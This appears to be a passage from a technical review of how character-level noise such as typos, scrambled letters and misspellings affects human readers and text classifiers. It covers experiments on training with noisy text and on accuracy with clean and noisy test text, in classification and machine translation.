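The figures for swaps and substitutions come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Comprehension also suffered under every kind of substitution except replacing letters inside a word with similar ones. A swap keeps all the letters for the reader to rearrange, while a substitution replaces a letter with a misleading one.

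In principle, random deletions fall between the two, since they remove letters without adding wrong ones. "Problm" is easier to recognise than "problky", but repeated deletions shorten words and eventually make them ambiguous.

People can cope with errors in a large share of the words. In *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, Hahn, Bisk and colleagues (2019) had 16 people read 20 newspaper articles in which either 10% or 50% of the words had errors. The errors were either swaps of neighbouring letters, such as "innocetn", or real misspellings, such as "inocent". After each article, the participants answered a multiple-choice question with four options.

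Readers answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% in an earlier experiment that used the same articles without errors. They spent about 11% longer on words with errors than on correct ones. At the higher error rate, they also slowed down on the correct words. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to the damaged context, which makes the next word harder to predict. Swaps caused slightly more difficulty than misspellings, probably because misspellings are more familiar and contain more normal letter combinations.

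Choosing among four answers resembles classification, so readers must be able to assign many labels correctly even with an error in every second word, at least when the errors are swaps or ordinary misspellings. With five-letter words, that is only about one error per ten letters. The participants' comprehension never broke down, so the experiment does not show the most noise readers can tolerate. That limit is presumably much lower for random substitutions.

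*Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) notes that experts disagree about how much character noise people notice. It argues that a model should not be expected to give the same answer as before when noise may prevent people from understanding the text. A drop in accuracy on such text is not necessarily a fault in the model.

### How machines read scrambled words

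Scrambling the inside of a word loses information only if two words become indistinguishable, as "form" and "from" do. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. They sorted the inner letters of each word alphabetically, which gives every scrambled version of a word the same spelling. Only 1,372 of almost 1.1 million distinct words then shared a spelling with another word. When they sorted all the letters, the number rose to 13,904.

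They conclude that such words are relatively rare. That is true of the vocabulary, but not of ordinary text when all the letters in each word are sorted, because some of these words are very common. For example, "who" becomes identical to "how", and "with" to "whit". The 13,904 words occur about 36 million times in a collection of roughly 100 million words. When only the inner letters are sorted, ambiguous words occur about 2.5 million times.

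Sperduti and Moreo then tested whether context separates these words. They removed each ambiguous word from its sentence and had BERT choose among the candidates. BERT chose correctly about 97% of the time under both kinds of sorting. Many of the choices were easy, since "with" fits far more sentences than "whit". When the right word was "spectre" and the alternative "sceptre", BERT was right only 39% of the time. The rest of each sentence was also clean, and a fully scrambled sentence would give BERT less help.

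In a further experiment, small BERT models were trained from scratch on clean text, text with sorted inner letters, or fully sorted text, then tested on several tasks with the same kind of text. On film-review sentiment, they scored 84.7%, 78.5% and 85.8% respectively. On judging whether sentences were grammatical, they scored 0.195, 0.106 and 0.072, where zero is chance level. All three models were poor at judging grammar, and sorting clearly made them worse, but sentiment could still be classified even from fully sorted text.

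The sentiment scores also show that accuracy does not measure information. A program can turn text with sorted inner letters into fully sorted text without seeing the original. By the data-processing inequality, the fully sorted text cannot contain more information about the label, yet the model trained on it scored seven points higher. With four times as much training, the model for sorted inner letters reached 84.2%, so most of its shortfall came from too little training, not missing information.

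Large language models can read scrambled words without any such special training. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news sentences, leaving numerals intact. One sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", for "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". When they told GPT-4 to restore the original sentences, its answers reduced the edit distance to the clean text by more than 95%.

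They also had models answer multiple-choice questions about the scrambled sentences. To see how much a model could answer without reading them, they replaced all the scrambled letters with random ones. They then calculated

(accuracy on scrambled text − accuracy on random letters) / (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on random letters).

GPT-4 scored 87.8% on this measure. Unlike ordinary retention, it gives no credit for guessing or for facts that the model already knew.

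When Cao and colleagues scrambled the letters in every word of a set of maths questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 53% to 30%, while the more capable GPT-4's fell only from 67% to 64%. GPT-3.5 failed even though the scrambled text still contained nearly everything needed for the answers. Cao and colleagues did not test people, but they considered fully scrambled text difficult for human readers too, so GPT-4 may well have coped with more noise than people can. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its result is best treated as a minimum for what machines can do with scrambled text.

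Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Word Form Matters* that smaller open models have more trouble with scrambled words. They scrambled some or all of the inner letters of long words, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship", and gave them to three Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal vector for the scrambled word with its vector for the correct one. The two became almost identical by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but their similarity reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

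Removing the surrounding words hardly changed these results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the letters of the word itself, whereas people turn to context when the letters are not enough. The evidence is indirect because similar vectors don't guarantee a correct answer, and a model may still use context later to choose between labels.

### Plausible text and preserved labels

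Coulombe required altered training text to keep its label, and also adopted an earlier author's "golden rule of plausibility", that a person should not be able to tell altered text from original text.

Noisy text should look plausible and keep its original label, but character noise often satisfies one of these rules and breaks the other. Plausibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a label. "The boy cuold not slove the probelm" is visibly misspelled, but its meaning is clear. "The film is now dull", one letter away from "The film is not dull", looks normal but has the wrong label.

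The plausibility rule makes more sense if altered text only has to look like something a person might have typed. Coulombe himself recommended adding common misspellings, which would fail the strict version. Zhao and colleagues' typo generator largely passes the looser test in English, where people judged two thirds of its sentences natural. Text that passes resembles what a classifier will receive from real users, but its label still has to be checked separately.

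Coulombe claims that light noise preserves meaning and strong noise destroys it. The reading experiments support the first claim, but only on average, because a single unlucky edit can change a label at any noise rate. Whether the second claim holds depends on the kind of noise. Scrambling every word left GPT-4 with most of the information it needed, while replacing every letter at random would leave almost none.

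He also suggested combining at most two alterations, since each one risks moving the text further from its original meaning. For character noise, the number of alterations is a poor measure of that risk, because five rounds at a 1% rate change at most about 5% of the characters, far fewer than one round at 40%.

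## How training on noisy text affects accuracy on clean text

Coulombe wanted altered text to keep its label because he planned to train classifiers on it. Training on text with typos should make a classifier more accurate on such text, but many classifiers mostly process clean text, and it is less obvious why the training would improve accuracy on that.

The usual argument for training on noisy text is that it reduces overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of the training texts. In a small collection, one actor's name may occur only in favourable reviews, and a network can learn to treat the name as praise. If noise sometimes garbles the name, the network is more likely to use the rest of the review too.

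### Mixing clean and noisy text

Training reduces a classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. With both clean and noisy text, it reduces a weighted sum:

*L* = (1 − *λ*) *L*(clean) + *λ* *L*(noisy).

*L*(clean) is the average loss on the original texts, *L*(noisy) is the average loss on altered texts with the original labels, and *λ* is the share of altered texts. If a developer keeps each original and adds *k* altered copies, *λ* = *k*/(*k* + 1). This makes *λ* 83% with five copies and 94% with the 16 copies used in AEDA's main experiment. The total amount of noise depends on both this share and how heavily each text is altered.

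The noisy term can't lower the best loss a network could reach on its clean training texts. Any benefit has to appear on new texts, or come from making a good solution easier to find.

### Small noise as a penalty on steep responses

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the effect of noise on inputs that can vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel. Take a network with one input *x*, an output *y* and a correct answer *t*. During training, add a random amount *ξ* to the input, with an average of zero and a variance of *η*². If *ξ* is small, the output is approximately

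*y*(*x* + *ξ*) ≈ *y* + *ξy*′ + ½*ξ*²*y*″,

where *y*′ is the slope of the output at *x* and *y*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. The terms with a single *ξ* cancel, because *ξ* averages zero, which leaves

(*y* − *t*)² + *η*²[(*y*′)² + (*y* − *t*)*y*″].

The first term is the ordinary error. Bishop showed that the last term can be dropped when the noise is small, because the errors *y* − *t* average almost zero for each input at the best solution. The noise therefore acts like a penalty of *η*²(*y*′)² on steep responses. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a slope of 1 adds 0.01 to the error and a slope of 10 adds 1. The penalty makes the network less likely to bend sharply to fit individual examples.

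Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. For a given slope, this penalty is largest where the output is close to 0 or 1.

The result holds only for small noise because the derivation ignores *ξ*³ and higher powers. If *ξ* is large, the output may rise and fall several times between *x* and *x* + *ξ*, so the slope at *x* is of little use for predicting the output further away.

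Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, described the effect of training with noise as blurring, because the network in effect learns a target averaged over nearby inputs. A little blur smooths out quirks of the training data, but a lot would merge regions that should have different labels. They also noted that the examples must be presented many more times for the noise to average out.

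### Letters cannot change by a small amount

Letters are discrete, so character noise cannot change one slightly. Replacing "c" with "k" swaps one embedding vector for another, and with a subword tokeniser it may swap several at once. Lowering the noise rate makes these changes less frequent but not smaller. The changes also do not average to zero, because replacing "e" with random other letters moves its vector, on average, towards the mean of the other letters' vectors.

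A similar formula for characters uses whole edits instead of slopes. If each character of a text has a small probability *p* of an edit, and two edits in the same text are rare, the average loss is about

*L*(*x*) + *p* Σ[*L*ᵢ − *L*(*x*)].

Here *L*(*x*) is the loss on the clean text, *L*ᵢ is the average loss after an edit to character *i*, and the sum covers all characters. Training penalizes the classifier for each character where an edit would raise the loss. Like Bishop's penalty, this discourages dependence on small details.

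However, the formula applies only when there is far less than one edit per text on average. At a 5% rate, a 40-character sentence gets two edits on average and a 4,000-character review gets 200. The effect of realistic levels of character noise on clean accuracy therefore has to be measured by experiment.

### What unreadable text can teach

Bishop's paper also gives the best possible output for any input, which is the average of the correct answers for that input. For a classifier, this is the probability of each label given the text. Suppose 70% of the training reviews are favourable and noise replaces every letter with a random one. For nearly all of these reviews, the best output is then about a 70% probability of being favourable, so the network learns how common the label is.

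The network may also overfit to an accidental pattern, which noise was supposed to prevent. Replacing letters at random leaves word lengths and punctuation in place, so if the unfavourable reviews in a small training set happen to contain more commas, the network can reduce its loss by counting commas.

Training on unreadable copies doesn't have to ruin accuracy on clean text, because a flexible enough network could learn to respond differently to gibberish and ordinary sentences. But the unreadable copies use up training steps, and when *λ* is 94%, the clean texts have only 6% of the weight.

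Wrong labels are a smaller problem when the noise is light, because random letters rarely turn "not dull" into "now dull". Suppose as many unfavourable reviews originally contained "now dull" as favourable reviews contained "not dull". At a 5% noise rate, only 0.2% of the noisy reviews with "now" would have the wrong label.

### Coulombe's film reviews

Coulombe hesitated to call noise a form of data augmentation because he thought it generally does more for robustness than for learning new patterns. He decided to settle the question with an experiment.

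He used 1,000 favourable and 1,000 unfavourable reviews from IMDb, an online film database, and generated five altered copies of each original text. He then trained four kinds of neural network with and without the copies. Two were simple networks with different numbers of layers. The others were an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory for earlier words, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. He also tried XGBoost, an established method that combines many decision trees. The accuracies, in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs, were:

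| Classifier | Original reviews | With character noise |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 74.7 ± 2.4 | 83.1 ± 1.7 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 76.4 ± 3.6 | 85.2 ± 0.7 |
| LSTM | 57.6 ± 2.7 | 65.2 ± 1.6 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 54.3 ± 2.8 | 67.4 ± 1.3 |
| XGBoost (one run) | 81.0 | 83.5 |

The networks' results are averages of 15 to 30 runs, and their gains are far too large to be due to chance. XGBoost's gain is less certain. Its reported accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 reviews. If so, the gain would amount to five more reviews classified correctly.

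The networks had a lot of room to improve. Coulombe notes that well-tuned networks can exceed 90% accuracy on these reviews, but his bidirectional LSTM started barely above the 50% expected from guessing. He used no dropout, pretrained word vectors or tuning, in order to isolate the effect of augmentation. That was reasonable for a feasibility test, but it doesn't show how much adding noise would improve a network that already has other protection against overfitting.

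He doesn't state the noise rate, so the experiment can't help locate his boundary between light and strong noise. He also didn't test the networks on noisy text, where he expected the main benefit.

Some of the gain may also have come from longer training. A network that makes five passes through 1,600 training reviews processes 8,000 texts without augmentation and 48,000 with five extra copies of each review, so augmentation gives it six times as many parameter updates. Coulombe allowed up to ten passes but stopped training when progress ended, usually after three to seven. He argued that further passes would not have helped. But a network may stop improving for a few passes and then improve again, especially if it has hardly learned anything yet.

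Besides character noise, he tried five other augmentation methods, which were common misspellings, synonyms, pattern-based rewording (such as "I am" for "I'm"), grammatical rearrangement, and translation into another language and back. Averaged over the four networks, accuracy was 65.7% without augmentation, 75.2% with character noise, and between 73.1% and 76.3% across all six methods. Such similar gains from such different changes suggest a shared cause, which could be the extra training or the extra variety. Training on exact copies of the reviews could have separated the two, but he did not test this.

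### Exact copies as a comparison

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, did run that test, with BERT and other forms of augmentation. They used five classification tasks, including film-review sentiment, irony in tweets and question types. In one experiment, they started from 10 or 20 labelled examples and kept training until BERT had gone 50 passes without improving. In another, they used several hundred examples but only four to eight passes. The average scores, in per cent, were:

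| Added training text | 10 examples, long training | 20 examples, long training | Several hundred examples, short training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 56.6 | 75.8 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 | 78.6 |
| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 | 77.8 |
| AEDA | 50.5 | 56.2 | 77.6 |
| New real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 | 82.4 |

After long training, the altered copies made almost no difference. After short training they helped, but exact copies helped more. Piedboeuf and Langlais conclude that this kind of augmentation mainly gives the network more time to learn, and that earlier studies overestimated its benefit because they trained their baselines too little. Their baseline for film reviews scored 60.6%, compared with 52.9% in earlier work with the same amount of data.

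They did not test character noise or small networks like Coulombe's, so his gains may also have had another source. Still, their results make it likely that extra training explains part of the gains, and show that a fair test of noise needs a baseline trained on exact copies of the text.

### How many words to alter

The most systematic test of dose comes from Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, who altered words instead of characters. EDA makes each copy of a sentence with one of its four operations, chosen at random. Wei and Zou tested it with a recurrent and a convolutional network on the five datasets that Karimi and colleagues later used for AEDA. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

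| Training text | 500 examples | 2,000 | 5,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| With EDA | 79.9 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 88.6 |

They then tried each operation alone, altering 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words:

| Operation | Effect on clean accuracy as the share of words rises |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | Helps at low rates, does harm at high ones |
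| Insert synonyms | Fairly steady gain at all rates |
| Swap words | Large gain up to 20%, smaller from 30% |
| Delete words | Largest gain at low rates, severe harm at high ones |

Insertion probably stayed harmless because it is the only operation that keeps all the original words in their original order. A sentence that has lost half its words may be unintelligible, in which case the network is trained on a label that the text no longer supports.

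Altering about 10% of the words worked well for every operation. Wei and Zou recommend adding 16 copies of each sentence with 5% of the words altered when there are 500 training examples, and four copies with 10% altered when there are 5,000 or more. Adding more than four copies did not help on the larger training sets.

Word deletion rates can be roughly converted to character noise rates for a classifier with a word vocabulary, because it loses a misspelt word almost as completely as a deleted one. With five-letter words, a character noise rate of 2% damages about 10% of the words, and a rate of 13% damages about half. If deletion is a good guide, character noise in the training text should improve such a classifier's accuracy on clean text most at a rate of a few per cent, and reduce it well before the rate reaches 13%. A classifier that takes characters as input could probably tolerate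 more noise, because it can still use the intact letters.

Wei and Zou also checked whether the altered sentences kept their labels. They trained a network on original product comments, ran it on altered ones, and found that its internal vectors for the altered comments were close to those for the originals. This is weak evidence that the labels were preserved, because a network insensitive to a missing "not" would produce similar vectors even though the label had changed.

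The baselines in *EDA* were stronger than Coulombe's. According to its supplement, the recurrent network already used dropout, and both networks started from pretrained word vectors. Training stopped after three passes through the data without improvement, but the added copies made each pass longer, so the augmented networks still had much longer to improve before stopping.

The smaller gains are also uncertain. When Karimi and colleagues tested EDA on the same datasets, it lowered accuracy with 2,000 or more examples.

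### When small training sets got worse

EDA helped most when there was little training data. *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* found the opposite in tests of whether two questions mean the same thing. It applied a revised version of EDA to Chinese and English question pairs and trained three kinds of small neural network on them. It altered 10% or 20% of the words, depending on the operation. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

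| Original training pairs | Chinese, original | Chinese, augmented | English, original | English, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59.6 | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| 50,000 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| 100,000 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| 150,000 | not tested | not tested | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| Full set (about 240,000 or 260,000) | 73.8 | 75.9 | 77.2 | 77.9 |

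Augmentation began to help at about 50,000 pairs in Chinese and 150,000 in English. When the study applied each operation separately to the Chinese questions, augmentation began to help at about 100,000 pairs.

The task is a plausible reason. A film review can lose a few words and still be favourable, but "How do I sell a car?" no longer matches its paired question without "sell". The altered pair keeps the label "match", so the network learns from a false example. The study suggests that a network needs many genuine pairs to overcome such errors. It also notes that its program, unlike EDA, never produces duplicates, so the altered texts may have differed more from the originals.

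These results also limit how far extra training can explain the gains in other studies. The augmented training sets were 9 to 15 times as large as the originals, and every network made three passes, so augmentation gave it many more updates. Accuracy still fell on the small sets. Most of the networks were overfitting within three passes, so they did not need longer training. Extra copies seem to help mainly when a network has not yet learned all it can from the originals.

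### Pretrained and current classifiers

Wei and Zou expected EDA to do little for pretrained models such as BERT. Longpre and co-authors found that many augmentation methods bring no gain with large pretrained models. Their explanation, as relayed by Bayer and colleagues, is that such models already respond in much the same way to a sentence and its altered copy, so the copy teaches them nothing. Augmentation would then help only if it adds language patterns that are new to the model. Random typos may well be new, but clean test text doesn't contain them.

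*Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews earlier studies and similarly concludes that older statistical classifiers usually benefit a lot from altered text, while BERT gains less, and less still as the dataset grows. Coulombe's XGBoost, an older kind of classifier, doesn't fit this pattern because it gained much less than his networks.

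Brom tested noisy training on Laya, one of his two typed decision models. He trained it to classify requests to a digital assistant, using either clean requests or a set with half of them altered by typos, swapped words, missing accents, or missing capitals and punctuation. The altered requests replaced clean ones, so both versions had the same number of training examples, and longer training can't explain any difference between them. Averaged over three training runs, noise raised accuracy on clean text by 0.3 points in both Portuguese (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.8) and English (−0.2 to 0.8). The noise therefore had no clear benefit for accuracy on clean text, but any harm was very small.

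The results of Tao and colleagues are less reassuring. They trained two Qwen2.5 language models to classify news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment, with and without random wrong characters in some of the training text. Accuracy on clean text, in per cent, was:

| Model and task | Clean training text | Partly noisy training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | 67 | 68 |
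| 1.5 billion parameters, film reviews | 90 | 87 |
| 7 billion parameters, news | 76 | 72 |
| 7 billion parameters, film reviews | 91 | 91 |

Accuracy on clean text fell by 3 points in one of the four cases and 4 points in another, although Tao and colleagues write that it stayed within a point of the baseline. Part of those losses may be due to chance. The larger model, trained on clean news stories, scored 76%, 78%, 76%, 78% and 76% as the noise in the test text rose from 0% to 20%. More noise is unlikely to have improved its accuracy, so differences of 2 points probably mean little here.

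How a developer trains on noisy text can affect accuracy more than the noise does. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues trained existing models further on noisy text. At one learning rate, accuracy on later tasks fell to almost zero because the models had lost what they had learned before. At a tenth of that rate, the models kept their accuracy on clean text.

Damaging all the training text is also risky because it leaves the classifier with no clean examples. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) reports that genre classifiers became slightly less accurate when their training text contained artificial errors. Automatically correcting the errors restored the original accuracy.

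Even a change that looks harmless can lower accuracy on clean text if it removes a cue that the test text contains. Brom also trained Laya to tell fake news from real news in Portuguese. In this dataset, the fake stories contain more quotation marks, exclamation marks and full stops, and a simple model that used only such surface features, and no words, was right 81% of the time. When Brom removed punctuation and capitals from all the training text, Laya's accuracy on the original test stories fell from 98.3% to 90.9%.

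That loss may not occur on fake news from other sources. The test stories come from the same collection as the training stories and are punctuated the same way. Stories from other sources may be punctuated differently, and a classifier that had learned to rely on the words might do better on them.

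## How training on noisy text affects accuracy on noisy text

The main reason to add noise to training text is to improve accuracy on noisy text, since it does little to improve a well-trained classifier's accuracy on clean text. Whether this works depends on how heavy the noise is and how closely the errors in the training text resemble those in the text the classifier will later be used on.

### Misspelt news stories

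In *How Much Noise in Text is too Much*, Agarwal and colleagues (2007) trained and tested classifiers on Reuters news stories with up to 100% of the words misspelt. They used two non-neural classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine, which both treat a text as a collection of separate words. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs under each label. A support vector machine gives each word a weight and places the boundary between two labels as far as possible from the training texts on either side.

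A program called SpellMess chose words at random and misspelt each one by inserting, deleting, replacing, doubling or swapping letters. Replacement letters came from the eight surrounding keys, most often from those immediately to the left and right. The accuracies of the support vector machine, in per cent, were:

| Words misspelt in the test text | Errors per 100 letters, if words have five | Clean training text | Equally noisy training text |
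|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| 40% | 8 | 85.1 | 86.4 |
| 70% | 14 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| 100% | 20 | 39.3 | 83.5 |

Even without noisy training, the classifier lost only about 5 points when 70% of the words were misspelt. News stories repeat the words that reveal their topic, and one correctly spelt occurrence may be enough. At this rate, a word that occurs three times in a story has a 66% chance of being spelt correctly at least once. At 100%, every occurrence is misspelt, which explains why accuracy fell to 39.3%. The topics are very unequal in size, so this may be little better than always choosing the most common one.

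Agarwal and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are quite robust to a high degree of typographical noise. When classifiers are trained on clean text, this holds for noise levels up to 70% but clearly not at 100%.

Training on noisy text prevented the collapse because the classifier learned to use misspellings as features. If "proift" occurs often enough in the training text, for example, the classifier can learn to associate it with company earnings, just as it does "profit". It can also learn a weight for "teh", but that spelling is little help in identifying a story's topic.

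A word has few enough likely misspellings for this to work. Deleting, doubling or swapping letters can turn "profit" into only 17 misspellings. If SpellMess's five kinds of error are equally common, these three account for 60% of errors. If "profit" occurred 1,000 times in the training text and every word was then misspelt, each of the 17 misspellings would occur about 33 to 40 times.

Such features help only if the same misspellings appear again. They would not help with "prof1t", which scanning software might produce but a typing slip would not. Because the same program misspelt the training and test stories, the 83.5% is close to a best case. A neural network that reads characters or subword tokens might do better on unfamiliar misspellings, since it can learn from parts of words.

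### Gains in neural classifiers

Brom's experiment on requests to a digital assistant gives the cleanest estimate for a neural classifier, because adding noise didn't lengthen the training. On requests that had typos in 10% of their words, plus other noise, training with noise raised Laya's accuracy by 1.6 points in Portuguese (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.4) and 0.8 points in English (0.1 to 1.5). In Portuguese, accuracy was 96.4% on clean text, 93.0% on noisy text after clean training, and 94.6% on noisy text after noisy training, so training with noise recovered about half of the accuracy lost.

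Tao and colleagues tested much heavier noise on the two Qwen2.5 models whose clean accuracy the previous section compared. Noisy training changed accuracy by this many percentage points:

| Model and task | 10% of characters altered | 20% | 30% | Accuracy at 30%, clean and noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, film reviews | +5 | +6 | +19 | 55% and 74% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | +2 | +5 | +13 | 46% and 59% |
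| 7 billion parameters, news | −3 | −5 | +5 | 61% and 66% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, film reviews | −2 | −3 | +5 | 57% and 62% |

Tao and colleagues emphasise the two most successful cases. When the larger model classified film reviews, training on noisy text improved accuracy on noisy text without reducing it on clean text. In the other two cases, noisy training lowered accuracy at every tested noise rate up to 20%. Across all four cases, accuracy rose by an average of about half a point at a 10% noise rate, slightly more at 20%, and 10.5 points at 30%.

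A 30% noise rate damages 83% of five-letter words, far more than ordinary typing does. At that rate, the models trained on clean film reviews were right only 55% and 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The large gains from training on noisy text therefore come from improving classifiers that barely worked. At lower rates, there was less accuracy to recover, and differences of a few points may be due to chance.

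The gain was smaller for sentence-embedding models. Tao and colleagues trained two versions of BERT on pairs of matching sentences. For one version, half of the pairs consisted of a sentence and a copy of it with character noise. With 10% of the characters altered, this version kept 59% of its clean similarity score, compared with 52% for the other. Its decay rate was 6.2 instead of 8.4, so its score halved at a noise rate of about 11% instead of 8%. But it did slightly worse on clean text.

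Models that are already robust to noise gain less from training on noisy text. Tao and colleagues trained existing language models further on noisy text and measured how often each model's most likely next token stayed the same when they altered 10% of the characters. Models that started below 50% improved by 7 to 16 points, while those that started above 60% did not.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

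Most of the evidence on transfer between kinds of noise comes from machine translation, which is a harder test than classification because a translation system has to get nearly every word right, while a classifier may need only a few. The usual measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network that builds a vector for each word from its characters. They used three main kinds of noise:

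- scrambling all the letters of every word;
- replacing one letter in every word with a neighbouring key;
- replacing words with real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, where a misspelling was available.

For each kind, they made a fully noisy version of the training text and trained a separate network on it. They also trained networks on mixtures, in which each sentence had one kind of noise. The BLEU scores for translation from German to English were:

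| Training text | Clean test text | Scrambled | Keyboard errors | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled and keyboard errors | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of noise removed almost all the harm from that kind but gave hardly any protection against the others. Even training on a mixture of scrambling and keyboard errors raised the score on real misspellings by less than 2 points. Training on a mixture of all three kinds worked on all of them, but the network scored about 3 points lower on each kind than one trained on that kind alone.

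The network's weights help explain why training on scrambled words did not protect it against other kinds of noise. Its filters normally detect particular letter patterns, but after this training they gave nearly equal weight to every position. The network had in effect learned to average the letters and ignore their order. This works for scrambled words, but a wrong letter still changes the average.

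Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 of the real German errors. Roughly 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were omitted letters. None of their artificial noise was designed to imitate either kind.

The excellent result after training on real misspellings may be partly due to memorisation. The German collection had misspellings for only 1,344 words, with an average of about 2.5 each, and Belinkov and Bisk used it for both training and testing. Many of the test misspellings would therefore have appeared in training, much like "teh" in the news stories. The result doesn't show that the network could handle misspellings outside the collection.

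### Mixed artificial noise and real misspellings

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They left 60% of the training words clean and gave 10% each a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. They also drew new noise on every pass through the data, so the network kept receiving different misspellings of the same word. They tested it on real misspellings, which it had not received in training:

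| Source language | Words misspelt in the test text | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 2% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| German | 10% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 54% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 25% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

At the highest noise rates, training on noisy text recovered half of the lost score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. With 2% of the German words misspelt, it made almost no difference, because the score had dropped very little.

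Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the better transfer to deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk had not used. To test this, they removed one kind of noise at a time from the German training text. The score on heavily misspelt text fell from 23.3 to 15.0 without deletions, 18.8 without insertions, 20.2 without substitutions and 23.1 without swaps. Each version had noise in 30% of the words, so the differences between them must come from the kind of noise and not the amount.

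The other comparison is harder to interpret. Training with deletions alone gave a score of 17.4, compared with 23.3 for all four kinds of noise together. But the deletions affected only 10% of the words, while the full mixture affected 40%. Some of the mixture's advantage may therefore come from its larger share of noisy words.

The importance of deletions fits the finding that a third of real German errors were missing letters. The two studies also differ in that Karpukhin and colleagues used a newer type of network, kept most words clean and varied the noise between passes. Together, the results suggest that training on artificial noise can recover some, but not all, of the accuracy lost to real misspellings if the noise includes the right operations.

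Training on noisy text can't prepare a network for every departure from standard spelling. On posts from the discussion site Reddit, it changed the translation score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French, and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that these posts contain few spelling errors but many new words, foreign terms and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique". Deleting an occasional random letter does not produce abbreviations of this kind.

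### Transfer in labelling tasks

Heigold and colleagues tested noisy training on morphological tagging, which labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as tense. This task is closer to text classification than translation is, although it labels words rather than whole texts. On English text, the accuracy of a network trained on clean sentences fell from about 95% to about 80% under three kinds of noise: scrambled inner letters, swapped neighbouring letters and randomly replaced letters. Training on the same kind of noise brought accuracy back above 90%.

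Training on one kind of noise sometimes improved accuracy on another, but the effect was not equal in both directions. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about 10 points and slightly lowered it on replaced letters. Training on replaced letters improved accuracy on both swaps and scrambled words. Training on a mixture of clean text and all three kinds of noise came close to the best result on each.

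Heigold and colleagues compared a translation network that took characters as input with one that took subword tokens. They trained both further on a mixture of clean and noisy sentences, half of them clean. BLEU on scrambled text rose from 5.4 to 20.0 for the character network, but only from 3.6 to 9.4 for the subword network. Both networks gained a similar amount on swapped and replaced letters, 4 to 6 points, but the subword network remained less accurate on noisy text. It also lost 1.2 points on clean text, while the character network lost 0.1. Noisy training evidently does not remove the disadvantage of words breaking into unfamiliar tokens.

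Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested transfer directly in classification. They trained a case-sensitive BERT to identify the purpose of a request, using one dataset about air travel and another of requests to a voice assistant. The largest losses came from putting the test requests entirely in capitals. The accuracies on these requests, in per cent, were:

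| Added to the training text | Air travel, in capitals | Voice assistant, in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.2 | 23.3 |
| Misspellings (20%) | 75.4 | 24.6 |
| Capitals (50%) | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| Every kind of noise, 10% each | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| Every kind of noise, in tuned proportions | 98.3 | 98.6 |

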